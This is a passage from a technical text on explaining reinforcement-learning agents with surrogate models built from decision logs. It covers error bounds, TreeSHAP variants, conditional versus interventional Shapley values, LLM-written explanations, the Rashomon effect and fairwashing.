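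When the surrogate acts in place of the agent, how quickly its errors build up depends on how they are spread across episodes. If it disagrees with the agent in 2 percent of steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one disagreement in 50 steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

The result is different if errors cluster. In the extreme case, the surrogate might disagree with the agent at every step of one episode in fifty and never in the others, so only 2 percent of episodes would contain a departure. Measuring the probability of a departure is therefore better than assuming that errors are independent. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) estimates it as the share of recorded episodes in which the surrogate would have chosen a different action at least once. An investigator can calculate this from a log alone, but the log can't show what would have happened after the first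 departure.

Theory puts limits on how bad the consequences can be. Suppose an episode has *T* steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and a surrogate *g* trained on logs disagrees with the agent's policy *π* at a rate *ε* in the agent's own states. Writing *J* for the expected total cost of an episode, Ross and colleagues give the bound

$$J(g)\le J(\pi)+T^2\varepsilon$$

The square arises because the first error can occur at any of *T* steps and can then spoil up to *T* steps that follow. With 50 steps and 2 percent disagreement, *T*²*ε* is 50, the highest cost an episode can have, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure. The bound can't be improved in general, because in some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of *T*.

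For DAgger, which trains on states the surrogate itself reaches, the bound is

$$J(g)\le J(\pi)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here *ε_N* is the disagreement rate that the best single surrogate could have achieved on the states visited during training, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with *T*. *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent can repair any error, as a simulated moon lander can correct a slight tilt, *u* might be 2. With 50 steps and *ε_N* at 2 percent, the middle term is then 2 instead of 50. If errors are irreversible, as a crash is, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears.

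Foster and colleagues prove a better bound for cloning with the logarithmic loss, under which the performance gap between surrogate and agent grows at most in proportion to *T*, not *T*². Like their comparison with DAgger, the bound assumes a deterministic agent with one fixed rule and a family of surrogates that includes the agent's own policy. If the family doesn't include that policy, the surrogate has what *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls misspecification error, which no algorithm or amount of computation can remove.

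*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no available model can represent the agent, any method that adds up errors step by step may choose a model that is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows with the length of the episode. This includes methods such as DAgger that collect new data as they go.

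Liu, Wei and Zimmert construct a simple case in which this goes wrong (*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, 2026). Of two candidate surrogates, the bad one often enters a state in which the good one would make a serious error. The good one would hardly ever reach that state on its own. But if the bad one collects the data, the state appears so often that the good one looks worse, and the procedure keeps the bad one. To fix this, they give less weight to states that a candidate would rarely reach.

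The problem is even worse for continuous actions, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors of simple imitation methods can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

These are worst cases, and many departures are harmless. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained decision trees to copy the neural networks that control simulated drone swarms. With carefully designed features, the trees agreed with the networks on 97.9 percent of 20,000 held-out records. If errors were independent, almost every 200-step episode would still contain a departure. Yet the probabilities of collisions and other outcomes calculated from the trees were within 0.6 percentage points of those found in simulations with the original networks.

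### Return as a test

Since some disagreements matter and others don't, one might judge a surrogate by its return, the total reward it earns in an episode. Qian and colleagues use return as their main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. They trained agents with three standard learning methods (DQN, A2C and PPO) on two Atari games and on LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, and let their three types of surrogate play in the agents' place. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its agent's, leaving out the A2C agents for the two Atari games, each of which only ever took one action.

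| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

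Linear regression fails because it predicts the action's number and rounds it, as if the numbers were quantities. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine.

In the last row, the tree agreed with the DQN agent in 78 percent of states and logistic regression in 73 percent, but the tree earned less than half of the agent's return and logistic regression earned almost twice the agent's return. Logistic regression is clearly better at the task, but it is further from the agent than the tree is by both measures, because a surrogate that behaved like the agent would earn about 100 percent of its return. The DQN agent was also one of the weaker agents, so twice its return may not be a high score.

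The power grid agent is a similar case. Although the tree agreed with it much more often than the forest did, the two surrogates earned nearly identical average rewards, 5,584 and 5,581, compared with 4,530 for the agent. Each surrogate kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, while the agent did so in 37. In at least 22 episodes, therefore, the grid failed under the agent but not under the tree, and someone investigating one of those failures would learn little from running the tree. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the surrogates did better partly because the agent drew its actions at random and sometimes picked a poor one, whereas the surrogates always made the same choice in the same state. They also found that the surrogates relied on different inputs from the agent.

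Return is the right test for an operator who wants to replace the agent with a controller that people can read, and who would welcome a surrogate that outperforms the agent. When the purpose is explanation, return is more useful for detecting differences. A clear gap in either direction shows that the surrogate behaves differently from the agent in ways that affect the outcome. Equal returns are weaker evidence that the two behave alike, since two policies can earn the same reward through different actions. Measuring return, like running DAgger, requires letting the surrogate act, so an investigator with only a log can't do it. They can still report fidelity separately for the decisions with the most at stake, such as those made close to people.

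### What a faithful surrogate can miss

A surrogate can match most of an agent's behaviour and still miss whatever makes the agent better than a simple rule. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) showed this with neural networks that predict numbers. One measure of fidelity for such networks is *R*², the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces.

On data about medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network. Eshbaugh also measured how well each model predicted the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 and the surrogate scored 0.67, which was lower than the 0.78 scored by an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate had reproduced most of the network's output, but not the part that made the network more accurate than the ordinary linear model.

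In a test on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained a network and its surrogate on middle-income areas. Fidelity was about 0.65 in those areas and almost the same in the richest tenth of areas. But the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas and more accurately in the richest ones. Someone who looked only at fidelity would have missed this reversal.

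These experiments used only linear surrogates and a few small data sets, and none of the networks was an agent. They don't show that the surrogates described the networks' output badly, since fidelity doesn't measure accuracy at the task. The results are a problem mainly for someone who wants to know why an agent does better than the simpler system it replaced.

An investigator with a decision log can easily check whether the surrogate has learned only a simple rule, such as "stop if an obstacle is within two metres". They calculate the surrogate's fidelity on just the records where the agent departed from the rule. If the agent follows the rule in 96 percent of records and the surrogate has learned only the rule, the surrogate's fidelity will be 96 percent overall but zero on the remaining records.

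## Turning the surrogate into an explanation

A forest that passes these tests may have tens of thousands of leaves, so the investigator needs a second tool to explain it. The tool either attributes each prediction to the input features or replaces the forest with something short enough to read.

### Built-in importance scores

Most software for growing forests offers quick importance scores. One counts how often the trees split on a feature, and another adds up the drops in impurity from those splits. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that both scores can fall when a feature becomes more important.

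One example uses two small trees that predict the risk of a disease. In the first, the risk is 80 for people with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, so cough has a larger effect there. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20 in the first tree and 25 in the second.

An older way to explain a single prediction is to follow its path down the tree and credit each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. For someone with both fever and cough, the first tree splits on fever, which raises the average from 20 to 40, and then on cough, which raises it to 80, so cough gets 40 points. The second tree splits on cough first, which raises the average from 25 to 50, and then on fever, which raises it to 90, so cough gets only 25 points. Cough has a larger effect in the second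 tree but gets less credit because the tree splits on it earlier.

Shapley values don't have this problem because they average over both orders. Fever gets 30 points in both trees, while cough gets 30 in the first and 35 in the second. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60-point rise in the first tree between the symptoms, the most common answer was an equal split.

### Two ways to remove a feature

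A forest's Shapley values depend on how the investigator treats missing features, and there are two main ways to do so. Conditional removal averages the forest's predictions over the logged states that share the known values. Interventional removal holds the known values fixed and fills in the others from randomly chosen records, even if the resulting combination never occurs in the log. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, define the two as follows, in slightly different notation:

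$$v_{\text{cond}}(C)=\mathbb E\,[\,g(X)\mid X_C=x_C\,]\qquad\qquad v_{\text{int}}(C)=\mathbb E\,[\,g(x_C,\,X_{\bar C})\,]$$

Here *g* is the surrogate's predicted probability of the action, *x* is the state to be explained, *X* is a state drawn at random from the log, *C* is the set of known features and *C̄* contains the rest.

Suppose the warehouse robot's surrogate is a single tree that splits on the obstacle and never uses the light. For a state with both present, the tree predicts a stop with probability 1, compared with an average of 0.5 over the log. Under interventional removal, changing the light never changes the prediction, so the obstacle gets the full 0.5 and the light gets 0. Under conditional removal, knowing only that the light is on raises the expected prediction to 1, just as knowing about the obstacle does, because every record with the light on also has an obstacle. Each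 feature then gets 0.25, even though the tree never uses the light.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a mistake. Drawing on Judea Pearl's theory of causality, they argue that dropping a feature means intervening on the model's input, so removal should be interventional. They also point out that SHAP was originally justified using conditional removal, while parts of the software approximated this with interventional removal. In their view, researchers who then tried to improve the approximation made SHAP worse.

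*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the use. Interventional values are true to the model because they show which features its output responds to, while conditional values are true to the data because they show which features carry information about the output.

For agents, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) uses conditional removal and averages over the states the agent visits under its own policy. A decision log is a sample of exactly these states. If there are only a few features, the investigator can average the predictions for the matching records. With many features, few or no records match, so the average has to be estimated with another model. Beechey and Şimşek train a neural network to predict the action's probability while hiding random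 sets of features from it. Once some features are hidden, many different states give the network the same input, so its best prediction is their average, which is the conditional value. They train it on the agent's own probabilities, but someone with only a log could use the forest's predictions instead.

### How TreeSHAP works

With 20 features there are about a million sets *C* to evaluate, and with 100 features about 10³⁰. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid evaluating each set separately. It has an interventional version and a path-dependent version. The path-dependent version is meant to give conditional values.

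Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, prove that the interventional version works. It compares the state to be explained with one reference record at a time:

1. Choose a reference record and a tree, and go through every route from the root to a leaf.
2. At each split, check whether the state and the reference record would take the branch that belongs to the route. If neither would, the route contributes nothing. If both would, the feature makes no difference at that split. If only one would, the route is open only when the feature has that one's value.
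3. At the leaf, count the features that must have the state's value (*a* of them) and the features that must have the reference record's value (*b* of them). If the same feature must have both, the route contributes nothing.
4. Otherwise, with *v* as the leaf's prediction, add *v*(*a*−1)!*b*!/(*a*+*b*)! to each of the *a* features and subtract *v a*!(*b*−1)!/(*a*+*b*)! from each of the *b* features.
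5. Add up the results over all routes, then average over the trees and the reference records.

The shortcut works because exactly one assignment of the relevant features leads down any given route. A feature can therefore make a difference only when it completes or breaks that assignment, and the formulas in step 4 give the share of all orderings in which it does.

In the robot's forest, half of the trees split on the obstacle and half on the light. Suppose the robot stops with both present. In an obstacle tree, a reference record with neither would end up in the "drive on" leaf, so reaching the "stop" leaf requires the state's value for the obstacle. This gives *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *v* = 1, so the obstacle gets 1. A reference record with both present follows the same route as the state, so the obstacle gets 0. Each kind of reference record makes up half of the log, so the obstacle averages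 0.5 and the light 0. In the light trees, the light averages 0.5 and the obstacle 0. Over the whole forest, each therefore gets 0.25. These add up to 0.5, the difference between the average stopping rate and the forest's prediction of 1.

The choice of reference records determines what the attributions explain. With the whole log as the reference, they explain why this prediction differs from the average. With a single record from two seconds earlier, they explain why the forest predicts a stop now but did not then, which is often what an accident investigator wants to know. Laberge and Pequignot describe such values as answers to contrastive questions. A reference meant to represent the whole log should be large, because the variance of the estimate falls only in inverse proportion to the number of records. Computing time grows in proportion to that number.

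### The path-dependent version

Lundberg and colleagues' original version needs no reference records. At a split on a known feature, it follows the state's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training records that went down each. To avoid repeating this for every set of features, it tracks the proportion of sets of each size that reach each leaf. For *T* trees with up to *L* leaves and a depth of *D*, its running time is proportional to *TLD*², compared with *TL*2ⁿ for the direct calculation with *n* features. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining a prediction by 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, took 0.08 seconds.

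The path-dependent version differs from true conditional values in how it weights branches. Suppose another robot slows down only when it is loaded and the floor is wet. Its log has 400 records with both, 100 with only a load, 100 with only a wet floor and 400 with neither. A tree that splits first on load and then on the floor reproduces the log perfectly. Of the 500 records with a wet floor, 400 show the robot slowing down, so the conditional value of "wet floor" alone is 0.8. The path-dependent version gives 0.5 because, when the load is unknown, it weights the two branches by the share of loaded records in the whole log, which is half, instead of the share among records with a wet floor, which is 0.8.

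*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) gives its own example of the same error. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) describes it as a hidden assumption that the features used for splitting are independent of the others. In simulations, *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) found that the assumption behind the weights produced a large bias. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) still class this version as conditional, so the label "conditional TreeSHAP" in a report can mislead if taken literally.

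The error can change which feature ranks first. When the robot is loaded on a wet floor, the path-dependent version gives load 0.45 and wet floor 0.15. A second tree that splits on the floor first makes identical predictions for every state, but the two values are swapped. The true conditional values and the interventional values are 0.3 for each feature with either tree. Filom and colleagues constructed a similar pair of trees and proved that more data doesn't solve the problem in general. A forest offers some protection because it usually contains both kinds of tree. If they are equally common in this example, the errors cancel and each feature gets 0.3.

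Separate attributions are easy to misread when two features matter only in combination, as these do. Lundberg and colleagues therefore also split the credit into a part for each feature and a part for each pair. With interventional removal, the pair "loaded and wet floor" gets 0.4 of the total of 0.6, and each feature alone gets 0.1.

### Choosing a version

Interventional TreeSHAP is the better default for describing a forest, because it gives exact values for the chosen reference records and depends only on the forest's predictions. However, the software may not run it by default. An older edition of the SHAP documentation lists interventional as the default, but the software switched to path-dependent when the user supplied no reference records. In the current documentation, the default is "auto". It is safer to choose the version explicitly and name it in the explanation, along with the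 reference records.

Interventional values also have a weakness. Computing them for the robot requires the forest to predict what happens when there is an obstacle but no light, a combination that no record contains. Half of the trees predict stopping and half predict driving on, only because they happened to split on different features. Conditional values avoid such combinations. But they depend only on predictions for recorded combinations, so two surrogates that agree throughout the log get the same conditional values even if one uses only the obstacle and the other only the light.

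Computing both kinds is an easy way to check whether features are related. For the single obstacle tree, one kind gave 0.5 and 0 and the other gave 0.25 each, and this difference shows that the features are related. But the check can miss a relationship, as in the robot's forest, where both kinds give 0.25 each although obstacle and light always occur together.

### Rules, smaller trees and counterfactuals

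Attributions explain predictions one at a time. Averaging their absolute values over the log ranks the features, but a ranking isn't enough to work out what the forest would predict next. To make that possible, the investigator can condense the forest into a short set of rules or a single small tree.

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways to do this, in 11 simulations and on 67 public data sets. Six could handle categories, and most agents' actions are categories. The table describes five of them. The sizes come from the three simulations with categories, and the strengths come mostly from the 39 public data sets with categories.

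| Method | What it produces | Splits or conditions | Main strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| inTrees | An ordered list of rules taken from the forest's trees | 5–9 | Closest to the forest's predictions on average |
| CTree | A new tree fitted to the forest's predictions, with features chosen by statistical tests | 5–9 | Close to the predictions when there are few features |
| OC-CART | An ordinary tree fitted to the forest's predictions | 5–9 | Close to the predictions on large data sets |
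| MRT | The forest's most typical tree | 25–76 | Closest to the forest in the features it uses |
| ART | A new tree built to resemble the forest's trees | 2–5 | Shortest |

inTrees, the method that came closest to the forest's predictions, treats every path in every tree as a candidate rule. It removes conditions that add nothing, picks the rule with the lowest error, sets aside the records that rule covers, and repeats the process on the rest. The selected rules form an ordered list, and the first rule that applies gives the predicted action.

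No method was best at everything. In one simulation, the answer depended on whether exactly one of two features was present, and 18 other features were irrelevant. RuleFit, the sixth method, came closest to the forest's predictions but used features noticeably differently. MRT had the opposite problem, because a single tree from a forest also splits on irrelevant features, and in that simulation it used most of the 18.

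These rankings give only rough guidance for decision logs. The data sets came from ordinary prediction tasks, and Mairhöfer and colleagues required every leaf in the CTree, OC-CART and ART trees to hold at least a tenth of the records. Leaves that large could easily hide an agent's rare actions.

A small tree fitted to a forest approximates the agent indirectly, so its errors can add to the forest's. If the forest matches the agent in 95 percent of states and the tree matches the forest in 90 percent, the tree could match the agent in as few as 85 percent. Fitting the tree to the forest is worthwhile only if it produces a better tree than fitting one directly to the logged actions. In Mairhöfer and colleagues' simulations of digit recognition, an ordinary tree fitted to the forest's predictions was more accurate than one fitted to the data when there were no irrelevant features, but less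 accurate when there were 17. An investigator can fit both trees and keep the one that matches the agent more often on held-out episodes.

Condensing the forest can also hide alternatives. A small tree fitted to the robot's forest needs only one split, on either the obstacle or the light, and a reader would not learn from it that the other feature would have worked equally well. The attributions of 0.25 each at least show both features.

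Another option is to search the surrogate for the counterfactual that changes the state least. In a single tree, this means finding the leaf with a different action that requires changing the fewest answers. Such explanations suit people who want to know what to do differently, but they are rare in research on agents, according to Saulières' survey. In the robot's forest, removing only the obstacle or only the light produces a tie, while removing both gives a clear vote to drive on. Nothing in the log confirms or refutes the two ties.

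### From a tree path to sentences

Most people who ask for an explanation want sentences, and a language model can write them from the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues test this approach in detail in their search-and-rescue experiments. They use a single decision tree as the surrogate because a forest has a separate decision path for each tree.

For each decision, the software turns the tests on the path from the root to the leaf into plain statements. It gives these to the language model along with the action, a description of the environment, an account of what the statements mean and three example explanations written by a human expert. One of the paths in these examples has 32 statements. Most of them report an absence, such as that the medic is not in room (2, 1), and only two report rubble in a room. The expert explains this path by saying that the engineer is moving east towards the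 rubble in one of those rooms. A path this long is hard to use without such a summary, but the summary adds a purpose that the path does not contain.

In their instructions to the language model, Zhang and colleagues describe the features on the tree's path as the ones the agent looked at when it chose its action. But they know only that the tree tested those features, and the agent may have used others. The language model is therefore likely to present the tree's tests as the agent's reasons.

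Measuring accuracy required agents whose intentions were known, so the evaluation used simple, specially written programs. The "Search" agents explore every room before they deal with rubble or victims, the "Rescue" agents deal with each one as soon as they find it, and the "Fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore everything else. The hardest cases were ambiguous states, in which Search and Rescue agents would make the same move now but different moves next. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4's explanations for each combination of agent, method and type of state.

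For Search agents in these states, the path raised GPT-4's accuracy in naming the strategy from zero to 90 percent, while a sample of the agent's recorded states and actions left it at zero. The path was less useful for details. The explanations got the type of target right in 80 percent of cases but the room in only 35 percent. GPT-4 assumed rescue by default, so for Rescue agents it named the strategy correctly 70 percent of the time without any information about the agent's behaviour. The path raised this to 90 percent.

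These figures apply only to decisions that the tree predicted correctly, because the system gives no explanation when the tree and agent disagree. The trees matched 83 to 100 percent of the agents' actions in search and rescue, but only 78 percent in Pac-Man and 75 percent in another grid game. In the last game, a quarter of the decisions would get no explanation, and these may well be the unusual ones that people ask about. Withholding an explanation is still better than giving a wrong one, as in the case of the vessel that reported a transit during a survey. The trees also had better training data than a log provides, because Zhang and colleagues used DAgger.

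The 29 people in the study, mostly university students, watched a robot move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Their predictions were better with the path-based text than with no explanation, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the paper's main text gives an odds ratio of about 4 and its appendix gives about 14. Predictions made with the path-based text were also better than those made with text based on recorded states and actions, and not significantly different from those made with explanations written by a human expert.

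The participants preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones. They showed no clear preference between the path-based explanations and those based on recorded states, even though the state-based ones had helped them much less. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the robot's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of some other robot. An investigator should therefore not treat readers' approval as evidence that an explanation is right.

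The participants also had to mark anything false or illogical in the explanations. Their marks were not significantly related to the details GPT-4 had invented, but this is only weak evidence that people can't spot invented details. The odds ratio was 1.6, and its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10, so the participants may have had some ability that the study was too small to detect. It would still be unwise to rely on readers to catch the errors.

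Software can catch some errors in the generated text. If the text mentions rubble in room (2, 2), a program can look up that room in the recorded state. It can't check in the same way whether the engineer was going there to clear the rubble, because the log doesn't record purposes. A text can therefore pass every check against the log and still be wrong about how the agent decided, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for their own explanations.

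## Why a surrogate can match every decision and give the wrong reasons

The forest trained on the warehouse robot's decisions matches the robot in all 1,000 logged records, so it passes any fidelity test on those records. But the robot stops only for obstacles, while half of the forest's trees split on the warning light. The attributions may or may not show this difference, depending on how the investigator removes features.

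### The robot and its forest compared

In one state, there is an obstacle, the light is on and the robot stops. The robot's probability of stopping is 1 when there is an obstacle and 0 when there isn't, whether or not the light is on. The forest's probability of stopping is the share of its trees that vote to stop, which is 1 when there is an obstacle and the light is on, 0 when neither is true, and 0.5 when only one is true.

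Shapley values for two features require four numbers: the average output when neither feature is known, when only the obstacle is known, when only the light is known, and when both are known. Both models average 0.5 over the log when neither feature is known and give 1 when both are known.

When only the obstacle is known, interventional removal keeps the obstacle and takes the light from a random record, where it is on half of the time. The robot stops either way, so its value is 1. The forest gives 1 with the light on and 0.5 with it off, an average of 0.75. When only the light is known, the obstacle comes from a random record. The robot then stops half of the time, so its value is 0.5, and the forest again averages 0.75.

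Under conditional removal, the value for "only the obstacle is known" is a model's average output over the records that contain an obstacle. The light is on in all 500 of these records, and both models stop every time, so the average is 1 for both. No other records have the light on, so the value for "only the light is known" is also 1 for both models.

| Known features | Robot, interventional | Forest, interventional | Robot, conditional | Forest, conditional |
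|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Obstacle only | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Light only | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the robot under interventional removal, the Shapley formula for two features gives

$$\phi_{\text{obstacle}}=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5\qquad\quad \phi_{\text{light}}=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

For the forest, each feature gets ½(0.75 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.75) = 0.25. Under conditional removal, each feature gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 for both the robot and the forest.

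The two models therefore have different interventional values but identical conditional values. A surrogate that used only the light would do even worse on the interventional test. Its interventional values would be 0 for the obstacle and 0.5 for the light, the reverse of the robot's, yet it would still match all 1,000 decisions, and its conditional values would be 0.25 each.

An investigator with only the log can fill in every column of the table except the robot's interventional one. That column depends on what the robot does when there is an obstacle but no light, or a light but no obstacle, and the log contains neither case.

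In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) call agreement in predictions "external fidelity" and agreement in how the models reach those predictions "internal fidelity". They note that internal fidelity is much harder to assess. The usual approach is to rank the features by importance in each model and calculate how similar the two rankings are. This is one way to measure attribution agreement, or how closely the surrogate's attributions match the agent's.

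### What agreement on the log guarantees

The conditional values matched because they depend only on how a model behaves on the combinations of feature values that occur in the log (the log's support). If two models behave almost identically there, their conditional values are also close on average, and a short calculation bounds the difference.

Let *f*(*x*) be the agent's probability of some action, such as stopping, in state *x*, and let *g*(*x*) be the surrogate's. Suppose the two differ by *ε* on average over the logged states:

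$$\mathbb E\,|f(X)-g(X)|=\varepsilon$$

For a set *C* of known features, let *Dₓ*(*C*) be the agent's *v*(*C*) minus the surrogate's. Under conditional removal, this is the average difference between the models among the logged states that share the known values:

$$D_x(C)=\mathbb E\,[\,f(X)-g(X)\mid X_C=x_C\,]$$

Within such a group of states, positive and negative differences can cancel, so the size of the average difference is at most the average size of the differences. Averaging these average sizes over all groups, weighted by the number of states in each, gives the overall figure *ε*. The average size of *Dₓ*(*C*) over the logged states is therefore at most *ε*, whichever features are in *C*.

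The models' Shapley values for feature *i* differ by a weighted average of *Dₓ*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *Dₓ*(*C*) over the sets *C*, with weights that add up to 1. Each of the two terms has an average size of at most *ε*, so

$$\mathbb E\,|\phi_i(f,X)-\phi_i(g,X)|\le 2\varepsilon$$

If the outputs differ by 0.05 on average, each feature's exact conditional Shapley values differ by at most 0.10 on average.

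One reason this limit is easy to overestimate is that *ε* measures the difference between the outputs that the attributions explain, not the share of wrong predictions. If 60 percent of a forest's trees vote to stop and the robot stops, the forest's prediction is right, but its output differs from the robot's by 0.4. A fidelity of 95 percent guarantees an *ε* of at most 0.05 only if both models output decisions of 0 or 1.

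The limit also applies to the average over all logged states, so errors in rare states can still be large. Suppose the obstacle is the only feature, the agent stops for it in 50 of 1,000 records, and the surrogate never stops. Then *ε* is 0.05. The surrogate's attributions are all 0, while the agent's are 0.95 for each stop and −0.05 for every other record. The average difference is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which is just under the limit, but the surrogate can't explain any of the stops.

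Finally, exact conditional values can agree without being informative. If a log records distances so precisely that no value repeats, any one feature identifies the record. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same share, for both the agent and the surrogate. To get useful values, analysts have to estimate the averages from similar records or with another model, and the limit does not cover the errors in those estimates.

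Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) proved a related result in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. It holds for every state, but it uses the largest disagreement anywhere in the support instead of the average. For models that output plain decisions, a single disagreement makes that maximum 1, and the result then rules out nothing. An average is therefore more useful for decision logs.

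Lin and colleagues also tested a numerical version of the robot's problem, with four features, the first two of which were always equal. One model gave those two features weights of 5 and 0, the other gave them 0 and 5, and the remaining weights were the same. The models' conditional Shapley values were almost identical, but their interventional ones could differ greatly. Lin and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable for models that agree on all realistic inputs to get equal attributions. That is fair if the goal is to learn which information goes with a decision, but it doesn't help someone about to replace the warning light.

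### Why interventional values have no such limit

The calculation fails at the first step for interventional values, because *Dₓ*(*C*) is then an average over filled-in states. Many of these may never occur in the log, and *ε* contains no information about those that don't. The surrogate that uses only the light has an *ε* of 0, yet its interventional values differ from the robot's by 0.5, so no bound that shrinks to zero with *ε* can hold.

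A result from Lin and colleagues shows how much room there is for a difference. For outputs between 0 and 1, it amounts to

$$|D_x(C)|\le q\,\delta+(1-q)$$

where *δ* is the largest disagreement within the support and *q* is the share of filled-in states that fall within it. In the robot's log, *δ* is 0. When one feature is known, half of the filled-in states combine an obstacle with no light or the reverse, so *q* is 0.5 and the models' averages can differ by up to 0.5. The surrogate that uses only the light reaches this maximum. When only the light is known, its average is 1 and the robot's is 0.5.

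If the features are statistically independent, the filled-in states have the same distribution as the logged ones. Interventional and conditional values are then equal, and the limit of 2*ε* applies to both. The problem arises only when some features tend to occur together, as they do in most logs.

The problem remains even if the log contains a few exceptions. Suppose the light is faulty, so that 10 of the 1,000 records have an obstacle without the light and 10 have the light without an obstacle. Of the other 980, half have both and half have neither. A surrogate that uses only the light is wrong in 20 records, so its fidelity is still 98 percent. For a stop with both features present, the surrogate's interventional values are still 0 for the obstacle and 0.5 for the light, the reverse of the robot's.

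The error barely shows in the conditional values. The robot's are 0.26 for the obstacle and 0.24 for the light, and the surrogate's are 0.24 and 0.26. The 20 records with unusual combinations are only 2 percent of the log. When one feature is known, such combinations are half of the states that interventional removal fills in, so it gives them 25 times as much weight.

This log contains enough information to choose the right surrogate. A decision tree trained on both features would split on the obstacle, which reduces impurity by 0.5, compared with 0.46 for the light. But the investigator could still get a surrogate that uses the light if nobody logged the obstacle. The same could happen with a forest in which half of the trees split on the light first. Only further splits that isolate groups of 10 records could correct those trees, and a minimum leaf size of 20 would prevent those splits.

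### The Rashomon effect

For most data sets, many models predict about equally well but use the features differently, and the robot's log is an extreme case of this. Breiman called it the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, apply the idea to surrogates. If *L*(*g*) is a surrogate's error in reproducing the opaque model and *g\** is the best surrogate in a family *G*, the Rashomon set for a tolerance *τ* is

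$$R=\{\,g\in G:\ L(g)\le(1+\tau)\,L(g^*)\,\}$$

If the best surrogate is wrong in 4 percent of records and *τ* is 0.25, the set contains every surrogate that is wrong in at most 5 percent. On the robot's original log, a tree that uses the obstacle, a tree that uses the light, and forests that mix the two in any proportion all have the same fidelity, so the set contains all of them even when *τ* is 0.

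Agents can differ in the same way. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examines policies that visit the same states and move between them with the same probabilities. A verification program confirmed that they matched, but the policies had different feature attributions, and they began to behave differently when the environment changed. Before the change, a log from one of these agents could equally have come from any of the others, so nobody could have used it to work out which attributions were right.

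*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* criticises the usual practice of choosing surrogates on accuracy alone, and recommends also checking whether different surrogates give consistent explanations. This check is easy to run because it needs only the log. Disagreement is a clear warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence, because surrogates of the same type can share a bias, such as CART trees' preference for features with many possible split points, and they can all lack the same input.

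### Picking a flattering surrogate

When several surrogates fit equally well, whoever publishes the explanation can choose the one that looks best. Suppose the warehouse robot responded only to the light, which would be dangerous if the bulb failed. Its maker could publish the tree that splits on the obstacle, since that tree matches all 1,000 records and makes the robot look much safer than it is.

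Researchers have mostly studied this trick with models that make decisions about people. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They wrote a program, LaundryML, that searches for short lists of if-then rules with a low value of

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement}+\beta\times\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

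Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the opaque model give different answers. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get the favourable answer, and *K* is the number of rules. Raising *β* makes the rules look fairer, but they usually match the opaque model less often. The program produced 50 lists of rules for each setting, and a dishonest company could choose among them.

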